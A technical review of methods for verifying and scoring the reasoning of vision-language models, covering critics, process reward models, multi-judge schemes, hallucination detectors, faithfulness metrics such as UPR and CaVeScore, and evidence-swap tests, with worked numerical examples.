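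A process reward model is trained to score the steps of a reasoning chain. Developers often use its scores to train another model, which then answers without it. It acts as a verifier only when a system uses its scores on the current answer. A model can also reread its own work, but this adds neither new evidence nor an independent check. Qian and colleagues found that prompting a model to reflect rarely corrects its errors.

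### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A verifier that rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones accepts 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted answers are right. A verifier that rejects half of each, as a coin toss would on average, catches 15 errors but accepts 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so still only 70% of the accepted answers are right.

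The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds of being right after acceptance = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

In the first case the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, which raises the odds from 70:30 to 280:30. In the second case the ratio is 1, so the odds do not change.

The benefit also depends on what happens to the 38 answers that the first verifier rejects, 14 of which are right. If the system discards them, users get 56 right answers instead of 70. If the model rewrites them, users get more than 70 right answers only if more than 14 of the new versions are right.

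Retrying until the verifier accepts an answer works well on easy questions. On a hard question, perhaps only 20% of attempts are right. If the same verifier is four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, half of the answers it accepts on that question are wrong.

### CoRGI: checking a finished chain

Yi and Shang (2026), in *CoRGI*, check each step against the image after the model has written the whole chain:

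1. A VLM writes the reasoning chain.
2. A small classifier decides which steps depend on the image, and how much.
3. For each of those steps, an object detector finds the relevant region, and a VLM describes what it shows.
4. A VLM receives the question, the chain and the descriptions, and writes the answer.

No part of this system formally accepts or rejects a step. A false step stays in the chain, and the last model has to detect that the description contradicts it. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent.

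| Benchmark | Direct answer | Reasoning chain | Chain with CoRGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 81.2 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 46.6 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| MathVista | 61.3 | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| HallusionBench | 60.3 | 57.2 | 61.2 |

Yi and Shang mainly compare CoRGI with direct answers, but comparing it with the unverified chain better shows the effect of the check. The check added 0.1 points on ScienceQA and 4.0 on HallusionBench, where most of the gain recovered points the chain had lost. The paper's largest gains were with an older model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, whose accuracy at choosing the right explanation for an answer rose from 37.1% to 53.0%. The chain alone raised it to 50.7%.

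Finding the right region made little difference to accuracy, which fell by only 0.1 points on ScienceQA and 0.3 on MMMU when the VLM described the whole image instead. Some of CoRGI's benefit may therefore come from processing the image a second time.

### Critic-V: a separate critic

A critic explains in words what is wrong, so that the model can revise its answer. To train one, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-V*, had GPT-4o insert one to five false details into correct answers about images. Three VLMs then wrote critiques of the altered answers. The main part of a critique's score is

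overlap = errors both inserted and named ÷ all errors inserted or named

If GPT-4o inserted three errors, and a critique names two of them plus one that isn't an error, the overlap is 2/4, so the score penalises false alarms as well as missed errors. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2-VL-7B to prefer the higher-scoring critiques. In use, one model answers, the critic comments on the answer and the answering model revises it. The table shows accuracy with Qwen2-VL-7B as the answering model.

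| Version | MathVista | MMT-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 61.4 | 60.4 | 80.7 |
| Model criticises itself, no critic training | 63.4 | 57.8 | 82.1 |
| Trained critic | 73.2 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

Both models started as Qwen2-VL-7B, so the difference between the last two rows comes from training the critic, not from a different model family. But the critic may also supply answers to the first model, as in one example where it correctly names Salem as the capital of Oregon.

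Critic-V did not help on every benchmark. It lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on MMStar from 60.7% to 56.2%. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, later tested the critic with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.7%, with a 5.4-point drop on MMStar. They were comparing Critic-V with their own method, which could have biased the result, but the loss on MMStar in both tests suggests a real weakness.

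A critic trained on inserted errors may also be worse at finding natural ones, because a detail that GPT-4o has added to a correct answer may be easier to spot than a model's own misreading.

### REVERSE: backtracking while writing

If the system checks the chain only after it is complete, later steps may already depend on an early error. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, trained models to check each phrase as they write it. Their method, REVERSE, adds three markers to the vocabulary: one opens a phrase that refers to the image, one closes a phrase the model is confident about, and one closes a doubtful phrase. The training data contain 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million with inserted hallucinations. Training skips the words inside the false phrases, so the model learns to mark such phrases but not to write them.

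If the probability of the "doubtful" marker exceeds a threshold at the end of a phrase, the model returns to the last confident phrase and tries again with more randomness. The system may also add the suspect phrases to the question as a hint. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the end of the previous sentence, and after 50 in total, it returns the text with a warning.

The threshold is very low because the marker's probability is usually small even after a hallucination. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent. AMBER is a captioning benchmark. The last three rows are from HaloQuest.

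| Measure | Original model | Threshold 0.003 | Threshold 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO captions with a hallucinated object | 50.0 | 37.0 | 13.6 |
| Objects covered in AMBER captions | 51.0 | 52.2 | 26.9 |
| Right on questions with a false premise | 17.1 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Right on questions the image cannot answer | 10.7 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Right on visually difficult questions | 39.5 | 31.5 | 18.7 |

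At the higher threshold, captions contained fewer invented objects without covering less of the image. The lower threshold cut hallucinations much further, but coverage fell by almost half, so the reduction came largely from leaving things out. Accuracy on visually difficult questions fell at both thresholds, apparently because the verifier rejected too many correct answers.

The improvement on unanswerable questions came partly from an extra instruction. REVERSE often left the answer empty, and the system then told the model to point out the false premise or missing information instead of answering, which revealed that something was wrong with the question. The caption results are better evidence that backtracking itself helps. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 7.8% to 7.2% with the new training alone, and to 6.0% with backtracking.

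### See It, Say It, Sorted: checking uncertain words

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *See It, Say It, Sorted*, intervene at single words and need no training. The system keeps a pool of sentences about the image, starting with a general description. At each word it calculates how well the likeliest candidates fit these sentences, and mixes the result with the model's own probabilities:

new probability = α × model's probability + (1 − α) × probability from the evidence

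Here α is the probability the model assigns to its most likely word. When α is 0.95, the evidence has little effect, but when α is 0.5, the evidence has half the weight.

If the probabilities of the two leading words still differ by no more than 0.08, a small second model, GRIT-3B, chooses between them by looking at the image. It also writes a sentence explaining what the image shows, which joins the pool. In one example, the model has to read a price tag behind a box. After mixing, "5" has a probability of 0.501 as the first digit and "3" has 0.480. GRIT-3B reads the tag as 300, so the system writes "3", and the new sentence helps the model with the remaining digits.

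*See It, Say It, Sorted*, a CVPR 2026 paper, reports relative gains of 16.5–29.5% on TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning. The largest is Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rise in accuracy from 37.0% to 47.9%, or 10.9 points. Mixing in the evidence without GRIT-3B reached 40.7%, so most of the gain came from the second look at the image. On RH-Bench, perception accuracy rose from 50.2% to 57.1% and reasoning accuracy from 39.6% to 46.4%.

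GRIT-3B scores only 30.1% on TreeBench by itself. A model that is worse overall can evidently still be a useful verifier, probably because choosing between "3" and "5" is easier than answering the whole question. The added time is also modest. Each call took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 to 13 seconds for a question without calls, and a typical question needed only a few calls.

### Visual process reward models

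Process reward models are useful for choosing among several complete reasoning chains. The model scores every step, and the system combines each chain's scores and selects the chain with the highest total. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced such a model, trained on about 400,000 examples, and VisualProcessBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model recognises incorrect steps.

A low score for a step can mean either that its logic is wrong or that the scoring model has misread the image. Scoring models also sometimes reward steps that are false. In an example from *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), VisualPRM rewards a fluent step about a cylindrical hole that is not in the picture. The paper's method checks the visual premises separately. The answering model lists what each step assumes about the image, such as "the radius is 2", and another model extracts facts from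 the image once, without access to that list. A matching function then gives each assumption a support value between 0 and 1, and the geometric mean of these values measures how reliable the chain's premises are.

If three assumptions have support of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43, so one badly misread premise has a large effect. When reliability is low, the method moves the scores of all steps that depend on the image towards zero. This removes the reward for the imaginary hole but also weakens the scores of correct observations in the same chain. The method depends on the answering model to list its assumptions, and misses any that the model leaves out.

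VisualProcessBench uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, so a verifier that approves every step scores poorly. VisualPRM's 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.0, the new model 67.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.1. GPT-4o mini, which several studies use as a judge, scored 53.6. *VRPRM* (2025) reports 69.2 for a reward model that reasons before it scores. These scores are for mathematical and exam-style problems, and none is high enough to rely on a single verdict.

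One model can serve both in training and as a verifier. Perceval, which Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, introduced, returns the exact phrases that contradict the image. In their training, each answer has an advantage A, which says how much better its reward is than the average for the same question. Words in flagged phrases get a lower value:

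A′ = A − α × |A|

With α = 0.5, a flagged phrase gets an advantage of 0.5 if the answer's advantage is 1, and −1.5 if the answer's advantage is −1. Training therefore rewards hallucinated words less, even when the final answer is right. Compared with the same training without the penalty, this improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results by about 4% on visual search and 3% on mathematics and charts. Mathematics results improved even though the penalty applied only to perception questions.

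Perceval can also act as a verifier when the trained model answers a question. The system cuts the answer just before the first phrase Perceval flags and has the model continue from there. Unlike the training, this requires running Perceval for every answer.

### VERDICT and the Nash-equilibrium method

Several judges can check the same step, each against a different criterion. In VERDICT, the answering model proposes three versions of each step. Three judges score the step from 0 to 1, one on whether the image supports it, one on whether it follows logically, and one on whether it is relevant to the question.

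Averages of 0.7 can hide different situations. Scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 indicate mild agreement, while 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 mean that one judge objects. VERDICT therefore adjusts each score towards the others:

adjusted score = (average adjusted score of the other two + λ × original score) ÷ (1 + λ)

A higher λ makes a judge's score harder to move. λ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. If their initial scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, solving the three equations together changes them to about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. The average of the new scores is 0.71, and their average distance from it is 0.11. VERDICT accepts a step only if the average is above 0.6 and the distance is below 0.1, so it rejects this step because the distance is too large. If the visual judge had given the 0.3 instead, the average would have been 0.66 and the distance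 0.12, so a low score from the visual judge counts for more. If no version of a step passes, the system uses the one with the best balance of high average and low distance.

Each judge gives one score without seeing the others', and a formula then adjusts the scores. If each judge is treated as trying to stay close to both its original score and the other judges' scores, the adjusted scores form a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no judge would gain by changing its score alone.

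Across the six benchmarks, VERDICT raised average accuracy from 66.3% to 70.2%. Choosing the step with the highest plain average of the same three judges reached 68.7%, so simply having judges accounted for more than half of the gain. The accept-or-reject rule is less convincing: on 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, accuracy was about 60.6% when the required average was set so high that no step could pass, compared with 59.0% at the chosen setting. Running VERDICT took 3.8 times as long as answering without it.

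*A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) described the same method in May, three months before the VERDICT paper. The two papers are not independent confirmation of each other, and some of their numbers differ. On CV-Bench-2D, which tests counting and spatial relations, the unverified model's accuracy is 49.3% in the May paper and 74.3% in the VERDICT paper, and the gain from verification drops from 22.2 points to 5.0.

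### Shared blind spots

All three judges in VERDICT are copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model that writes the answer. Different instructions make them look for different faults, but if the model misreads the fish's mouth when answering, the visual judge may misread it too. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the judges are confidently wrong, but they have not measured how often this happens.

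In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 answers were wrong. Suppose 10 of those come from misreadings that the verifier shares, and it accepts them all. It still rejects 80% of the other 20 wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so it accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. This means 80% of accepted answers are right instead of 90%. Adding a second verifier would raise the original 90% to about 97% if its errors were independent of the first's, but one that shares the misreadings would accept the same 10 wrong answers. Testing a verifier on other models' mistakes can therefore overestimate how well it will catch mistakes by models in its own family.

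A verifier can be useful even when it shares training with the model it checks. GRIT-3B comes from the Qwen2.5-VL family, and it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's TreeBench score by 10.9 points, compared with 6.2 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 6.4 for InternVL3-8B. If shared blind spots were the main limit, the opposite pattern would be more likely. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B started with the lowest score of the three, especially at reading text, so it also had more room to improve. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would compare two equally accurate verifiers, one from the answering model's family and one from another.

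*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of verifier, an object detector, which finds regions that match a phrase but does not write text. Detectors also make mistakes, and their scores can change with the wording, so the method searches for each object with four phrases, such as "a photo of a microwave" and "a microwave in the scene", and checks whether the results are strong and in the same place. Removing unsupported objects reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.4% to 32.8%. The method checks only whether an object exists, so it would not help with the direction of a mouth.

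### How robust are signals inside the model?

Verification takes less computation when it uses signals that the model already produces while writing, such as its attention or its uncertainty about the next word. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, Princeton University, October 2026) tested seven detectors that use such signals on image captions by six open models.

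Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, so the researchers added a deliberately crude detector that uses only a word's position, not the image or the text. Its average AUROC was 79.7%, compared with 81.2% for the Prelim Attention Score (PAS) of Hoang-Xuan and colleagues and 71.9% for uncertainty about the next word.

To test whether the detectors depend on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the caption. They also tried replacing those sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content but kept the object late in the caption. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the resulting drop in PAS. This largely confirms the suspicion that PAS measures how late a word comes, at least in this model. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, PAS outperformed position more clearly, 77.1% against 73.9%.

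They then swapped the image for a blank one but kept the original caption. A detector that uses the image should then fail, but PAS performed about as well as before. They also asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then came much earlier in the caption, and PAS did little better than chance, so a system that relied on PAS could stop working because a user phrased a request differently.

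REVERSE also depends on a signal inside the model, the probability of its "doubtful" marker. The Princeton study did not include REVERSE, but comparing this probability with word position would show whether the marker reflects the image or just the length of the caption so far.

Some internal signals add information beyond position. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 5,000 other images to combine position with the seven detectors. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance is 0.23 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and a perfect detector scores 1. Position alone reached 0.51, and adding PAS and a similar attention measure hardly changed this. Adding the other five raised it to 0.71, even though one of them, uncertainty about the next word, was among the weakest detectors when used alone.

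## How faithfulness is scored

Researchers can also add up a verifier's verdicts to score a whole model or system. Two recent scores do this. The unfaithful perception rate compares a model's steps with the image, while CaVeScore compares them mainly with retrieved text.

### The unfaithful perception rate

Uppaal and colleagues proposed the unfaithful perception rate (UPR) in December 2025, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. Claude first describes the image, then labels each sentence of the reasoning chain as a perception step or an inference step. It also labels each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image. Over a whole benchmark,

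UPR = unfaithful perception steps ÷ all perception steps

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of two pictured solutions contains more solute. The chain has four sentences: a plan, a count of five particles in solution A, a count of four in solution B, and the conclusion that A contains more. Only the two counts are perception steps, and one of them is wrong, so the chain's UPR is 50%.

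The plan and the conclusion don't affect the rate, so a model isn't penalised for sentences that no image could support. But the rate depends on how much the model describes. If the chain also correctly stated that there are two solutions and that each has 40 mL of solvent, the UPR would fall to 25% even though the count would still be wrong.

Under the judge's instructions, a step is unfaithful if it misrepresents or contradicts the image. The instructions don't make clear how to label a claim that the image neither confirms nor contradicts, such as "The fish is carrying eggs".

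To check the judge, two of the paper's authors counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in 300 chains. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement with their counts was 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unfaithful ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper treats values above 0.6 as acceptable, but on ScienceQA questions the figure for unfaithful steps was 0.56. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B did almost as well as Claude overall, with 0.94 and 0.66.

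These figures compare the number of unfaithful steps per chain, so they can hide disagreements about which steps are unfaithful. If a person marks the second step and Claude marks the fourth, both counts are one. Unfaithful steps were also rare, averaging 0.6 in a chain of 5.7 steps. The check therefore supports using UPR to compare models more strongly than using Claude to find the unfaithful step in a particular chain.

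### Rewriting unfaithful steps

Uppaal and colleagues also used a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to correct chains. Claude finds the first unfaithful step, and the model that wrote the chain rewrites that sentence while looking at the image again, with up to three attempts. The model continues from there, and Claude checks the new steps in the same way. The table gives results in percent for four reasoning models with 7 billion parameters each. MMEvalPro and MMVP are perception benchmarks.

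| Model and benchmark | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

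The UPR fell by more than half in every case, but one Claude model chose the steps to rewrite and another scored the result. In a separate test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced Claude 4 Sonnet's labels for unfaithful steps with an F1 of 97.8%. The models agreed much less with people, although the two statistics aren't directly comparable. Any unfaithful step that both models missed would remain after the correction and not count towards the UPR.

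The accuracy figures are better evidence because they come from an answer key. Accuracy rose in five of the six cases, though Ocean-R1's gain was only one question out of 300. Some of the improvement may come from Claude's reading of the image rather than from the model processing the image again. If a question has two options, feedback that the model's observation was wrong points to the other option.

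A lower UPR doesn't guarantee better answers. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMVP fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but its accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%.

Rewriting also failed to fix 2,217 of the 5,532 flagged steps, or 40%, after three attempts. The first attempt fixed 2,096, or 38%, and the next two fixed another 1,219. Most of the steps that the model managed to fix therefore needed only one rewrite, though the paper states this of unfaithful steps in general. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the visual knowledge to correct the steps it failed to fix. But a model can also detect a detail and still describe it wrongly. On *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences between paired images but only 58.3% for the faithfulness of its reasoning about them.

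### The five parts of CaVeScore

Rao and colleagues introduced CaVeScore in June 2026 to score answers that cite retrieved passages. It is a weighted sum of five parts, each between 0 and 1. The table breaks down their full system's score of 0.566 on ScienceQA.

| Part | What it measures | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that match the correct option | 0.871 | 0.4 | 0.348 |
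| Citation precision | How well the cited sources support the claims | 0.543 | 0.2 | 0.109 |
| Citation recall | Citations per factual sentence, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.241 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| AIS | Share of factual sentences that a retrieved passage supports | 0.408 | 0.1 | 0.041 |
| Grounding | How strongly the best cited passage supports the final answer | 0.197 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| CaVeScore | | | 1.0 | 0.566 |

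Accuracy makes up more than 60% of the total. A small, text-only entailment model checks whether a passage supports a sentence. The model is a version of DeBERTa with 184 million parameters.

Citation precision scores each citation 1 if the cited passage entails the claim, 0.5 if it neither entails nor contradicts the claim, and 0 if it contradicts the claim. AIS is named after the "according to" test, but it uses DeBERTa instead of a human listener. A sentence counts as supported if DeBERTa gives a probability of entailment above 0.35 for any retrieved passage, even one that the sentence doesn't cite.

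### Testing the formula

A passage about aquarium pumps neither entails nor contradicts the claim that a fish feeds on the bottom, so citing it earns 0.5 for precision. Suppose a model gives the correct answer and cites the pump passage after every factual sentence:

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.70

This is well above the full system's 0.566. It is also higher than the score a more careful answer can get. Suppose retrieved text supports only one of a correct answer's four factual sentences, and the model cites the right passage for that sentence and nothing for the others. Precision is then 1, and recall and AIS are 0.25 each. If the passage doesn't entail the final answer, the total is 0.675.

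Giving irrelevant passages 0 for precision would still leave the answer with the pump citations at 0.60. Its score would fall to 0.40, the credit for being correct, only if citations that don't support their sentence also stopped counting toward recall.

The paper also defines recall in two different ways. The main text describes it as the share of factual sentences that have a citation, but the formula in the appendix divides the number of citations by the number of factual sentences. By that formula, an answer with four factual sentences has perfect recall even if all four of its citations are on one sentence.

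CaVeScore checks image citations even less strictly, testing only whether the image number exists. If a question comes with one photo, "The mouth points up" earns full marks for citing image 1 even if the mouth points down. CaVeScore therefore never compares an observation with the picture, whereas UPR makes only that comparison.

The reported citation precision is also puzzling. It is 0.543 overall, but only 0.322 for text citations and 0.238 for image citations, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers it combines. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps an answer with no text citations scores 0 for text, and one with no image citations scores 0 for images, while the overall figure uses whatever citations the answer has. A version of the system that produces no citations has a precision of 0.000, which supports this explanation. If it is right, at least 0.221 of the 0.543,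 or about two fifths, comes from image citations that only needed a valid number.

Rao and colleagues report a "hallucination rate" of 59.2% on ScienceQA. This and the AIS of 40.8% add up to 100%, so the rate is in effect the share of factual sentences that no retrieved passage supports. It includes true observations such as "The mouth points down", which a general text about fish can't entail, and true background knowledge that the search didn't find. It leaves out false statements that a passage supports, so it is not comparable with a UPR or a CHAIR score. The version of the system that retrieves nothing still has an AIS of 0.125, which is unexplained.

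The paper also evaluates its verifier with these measures. The verifier should accept an answer if it is correct, its citation precision is at least 0.7 and its AIS is above 0.5. The verifier may therefore lose marks for accepting a correct answer based on a clear photo, because no text supports the observations.

### Seven sets of weights

The choice of weights could be seen as arbitrary, so Rao and colleagues recalculated the score with seven sets of weights, including the original. The full system always came first, the version with retrieval but no verification second, and the version without retrieval last. The gap between first and last ranged from 0.20 to 0.30.

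This shows that the ranking of these versions doesn't depend on the weights chosen. The full system would have come first with any weights, though, because the published totals imply that it leads on all five parts.

Changing the weights also can't show whether one of the score's parts is badly defined, because every version of the score uses the same five numbers. The comparison covers only versions of one system, so a different system that attached irrelevant passages to every sentence could outrank one that cites carefully. Even here, the full system has a component that adds citations to uncited sentences, which raises recall whether or not the citations are good.

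### Entailment models as judges

CaVeScore's quality also depends on how well DeBERTa recognises support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic judges with human labels for 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages. The table gives percentages.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
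|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90 | 54 |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 92 |
| RAGAS | 30 | 96 |
| DeBERTa | 25 | 97 |

DeBERTa missed three quarters of the supported claims, mostly because its threshold was too strict. When Goo and colleagues used its scores only to rank the pairs, its AUROC for separating supported from unsupported claims was 0.90, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.87 and AttrScore-3B's 0.88.

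When different judges scored the same set of answers by AI research assistants, the share of citations they found unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also disagreed about which citations were unsupported, with one judge accepting 60–80% of those that another had flagged. A rate of unsupported claims therefore means little without the name of the judge and its threshold. Cutting off source passages after a fixed length also inflated the rate severalfold, presumably because the supporting sentence was often in the missing part.

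A judge's error rates can also change with the material. If DeBERTa had accepted only 25% of the supported claims in the assistants' answers, it would have flagged most of those claims, but even the strictest judge flagged only 14–18%. We therefore can't assume that DeBERTa's result on scientific claims also holds for ScienceQA. Rao and colleagues report no human check of DeBERTa on their own data, and such a check could greatly change how we interpret their score. For example, if DeBERTa accepted half of the supported sentences and 5% of the others, an AIS of 0.408 would mean that retrieved text actually supported about 80% of the sentences.

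Goo and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with labelled examples. To catch 90% of unsupported citations, they sort the judge's scores for n unsupported examples from low to high and use the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 examples, this is the 90th score. The system flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. The method works only if new errors resemble the examples. One threshold was based on easy examples, which paired a claim with another passage from the same paper. It caught 37% of harder cases, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim.

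Large language models can judge support too. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters gave the same citation F1 as human annotators for 81% of 200 statements. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers and a language model agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim for only 69% of 80 claims, and that the model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. A large language model may thus have the opposite bias to DeBERTa's.

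Even a perfect entailment model would not fully measure the quality of citations. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators trace the origin of each statement in 1,200 answers. About 13% of the statements came from the user's question, earlier reasoning or parametric knowledge. They argue that these should count as "not applicable", not as failures. The share would probably be higher in a reasoning chain about a photo, because the chain also contains observations. Xu and colleagues add that a film script may entail a claim about inertia, but a physics book would be a better source.

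For single statements, an automatic version of AIS correlated with human ratings at 0.41, compared with 0.73 for Xu and colleagues' method. The comparison gives their method an advantage because the human raters followed the same principles it uses.

### Swapping the evidence

A chain can score well on UPR and CaVeScore even if the answer didn't depend on the evidence. To test this, researchers can swap the evidence and see whether the answer changes. In the fish example, they could replace the photo with one of a fish whose mouth points up. The answer should change from "on the bottom" to "at the surface". The two photos must have different correct answers, because otherwise the answer could stay the same even if it depended on the photo.

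A test that checks whether a model's answer changes needs a control, because some answers change for no good reason. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested language models on human rights cases, without images. They kept the facts of each case the same but asked about a different article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The verdict changed in 31.0–58.6% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question alone changed it in 13.8–23.3%, so part of the effect was instability. The same verdict can also be correct for both articles, so the researchers ran a separate test with cases where the correct verdicts differ.

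An unchanged answer can be hard to interpret. In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models chose a different ruling in at most 21.7% of cases. This is weak evidence that they ignored the precedent, because the rest of the text was unchanged and could still point to the right ruling. Similarly, if two retrieved passages describe where such fish feed, or the model knows it from training, removing a passage the model used may not change its answer.

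The same caution applies to *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, where wrong image crops barely lowered accuracy, because the models still had the whole image. Comparing models under the same test is more informative. On V* Bench, wrong crops lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for the paper's own model, which was trained to choose crops that contain enough information to answer the question, and by 1.6 points for Pixel-Reasoner. The paper's model therefore seems to depend somewhat more on the crops for its answers.

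The timing of the swap also matters. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They also added to the chain of reasoning a statement that the model would check the image again. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking then answered 34.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.8% when it had the second image from the start. Its accuracy was 85.4% when the request to check came from the user in a new message. The model could evidently read the new image, but when continuing its own chain it mostly relied on what it had already written.

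Models trained to reason at length were more vulnerable. After the swap, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B dropped 48.3 points and the ordinary version dropped 17.9. However, a swap this late tests whether a model rechecks the image, not whether it used the image in the first place. The result is compatible with the deletion experiment by Sammani and Deligiannis, in which models needed the image mainly at the beginning.

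*Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that a model's answer can also stay the same while its probability drops substantially. The study replaced the object that a question asked about with a different one, and models still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases.

*Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) therefore measures probabilities. In one picture, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A close-up of the woman's umbrella should make "red" more likely if the question is about her, and have no effect if it is about the boy. To test whether the effect of evidence moves to the right answer, the benchmark calculates

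transfer = increase for the newly supported answer ÷ increase for the original answer

with a maximum of 1. If a close-up of the boy's umbrella raises the probability of "blue" by 20 points, and the woman's raises "red" by 10 points once the question is about her, transfer is 0.5. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average was 0.512 for a standard way of combining evidence and 0.651 for the paper's own method. Each average covers only cases where the original evidence helped.

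Changing an answer to match new evidence isn't always desirable. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), language models usually accepted the reasoning implied by fake medical evidence. On a swap test, this would count as proper use of the evidence, and a model that identified the evidence as false and kept its answer would lose marks.

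## A complete pipeline that cites, verifies and retrieves again

CaVe-VLM-CoT, which Rao and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Canada published in June 2026, connects several existing models and uses the problems its verifier finds to decide what to search for next.

### The fish question, stage by stage

Suppose the question is whether the fish in a photo feeds (A) at the surface or (B) on the bottom. Before the first stage, a program shrinks the photo to 224 × 224 pixels, a captioning model describes it in a sentence, and another program reads any text in it.

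The first stage, the Extractor, writes search queries. It is a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, so it receives the caption instead of the photo. It writes queries of 3 to 12 words to look up key terms, tell the answer options apart or compare them. A fixed rule then adds one query per option. Even if the caption is only "a fish in the water", these extra queries should find passages about both surface feeders and bottom feeders.

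The Retriever searches a local collection by keyword and by embedding, merges the two rankings, reranks the results and adds snippets from a web search. At most ten passages go to the next stage.

The Solver is LLaVA-CoT, the 11-billion-parameter model trained to reason in stages. Its prompt requires a summary, observations that cite the image by number, reasoning and a conclusion. Every reasoning step must begin with either "According to" and a passage number or "From domain knowledge", which marks a step that has no source. The prompt also includes the rule that no citation is better than one that doesn't support the claim. If the Solver cites no text when the search found something substantial, or makes no observations when there is an image, it tries again with a little randomness.

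Another check can change the answer. A small model scores how well the reasoning fits each option, and if a different option scores more than 0.5 above the chosen one, the system switches to it without telling the reader. This catches cases where the Solver's reasoning supports B but its answer is A. It could also introduce errors, for example by switching to surface feeding when the reasoning discusses it at length only to rule it out.

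The Citation Injector adds a citation to each sentence that still lacks one, using the best-matching passage if it scores above 0.4. The scores come from the same 22-million-parameter model as the reranker, which estimates how relevant a passage is to a query. A passage about the jaw muscles of bottom-feeding fish is relevant to a sentence about where they feed, so it could pass without entailing that sentence. These citations are also unfaithful by design in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because they are added after the Solver has written the sentence.

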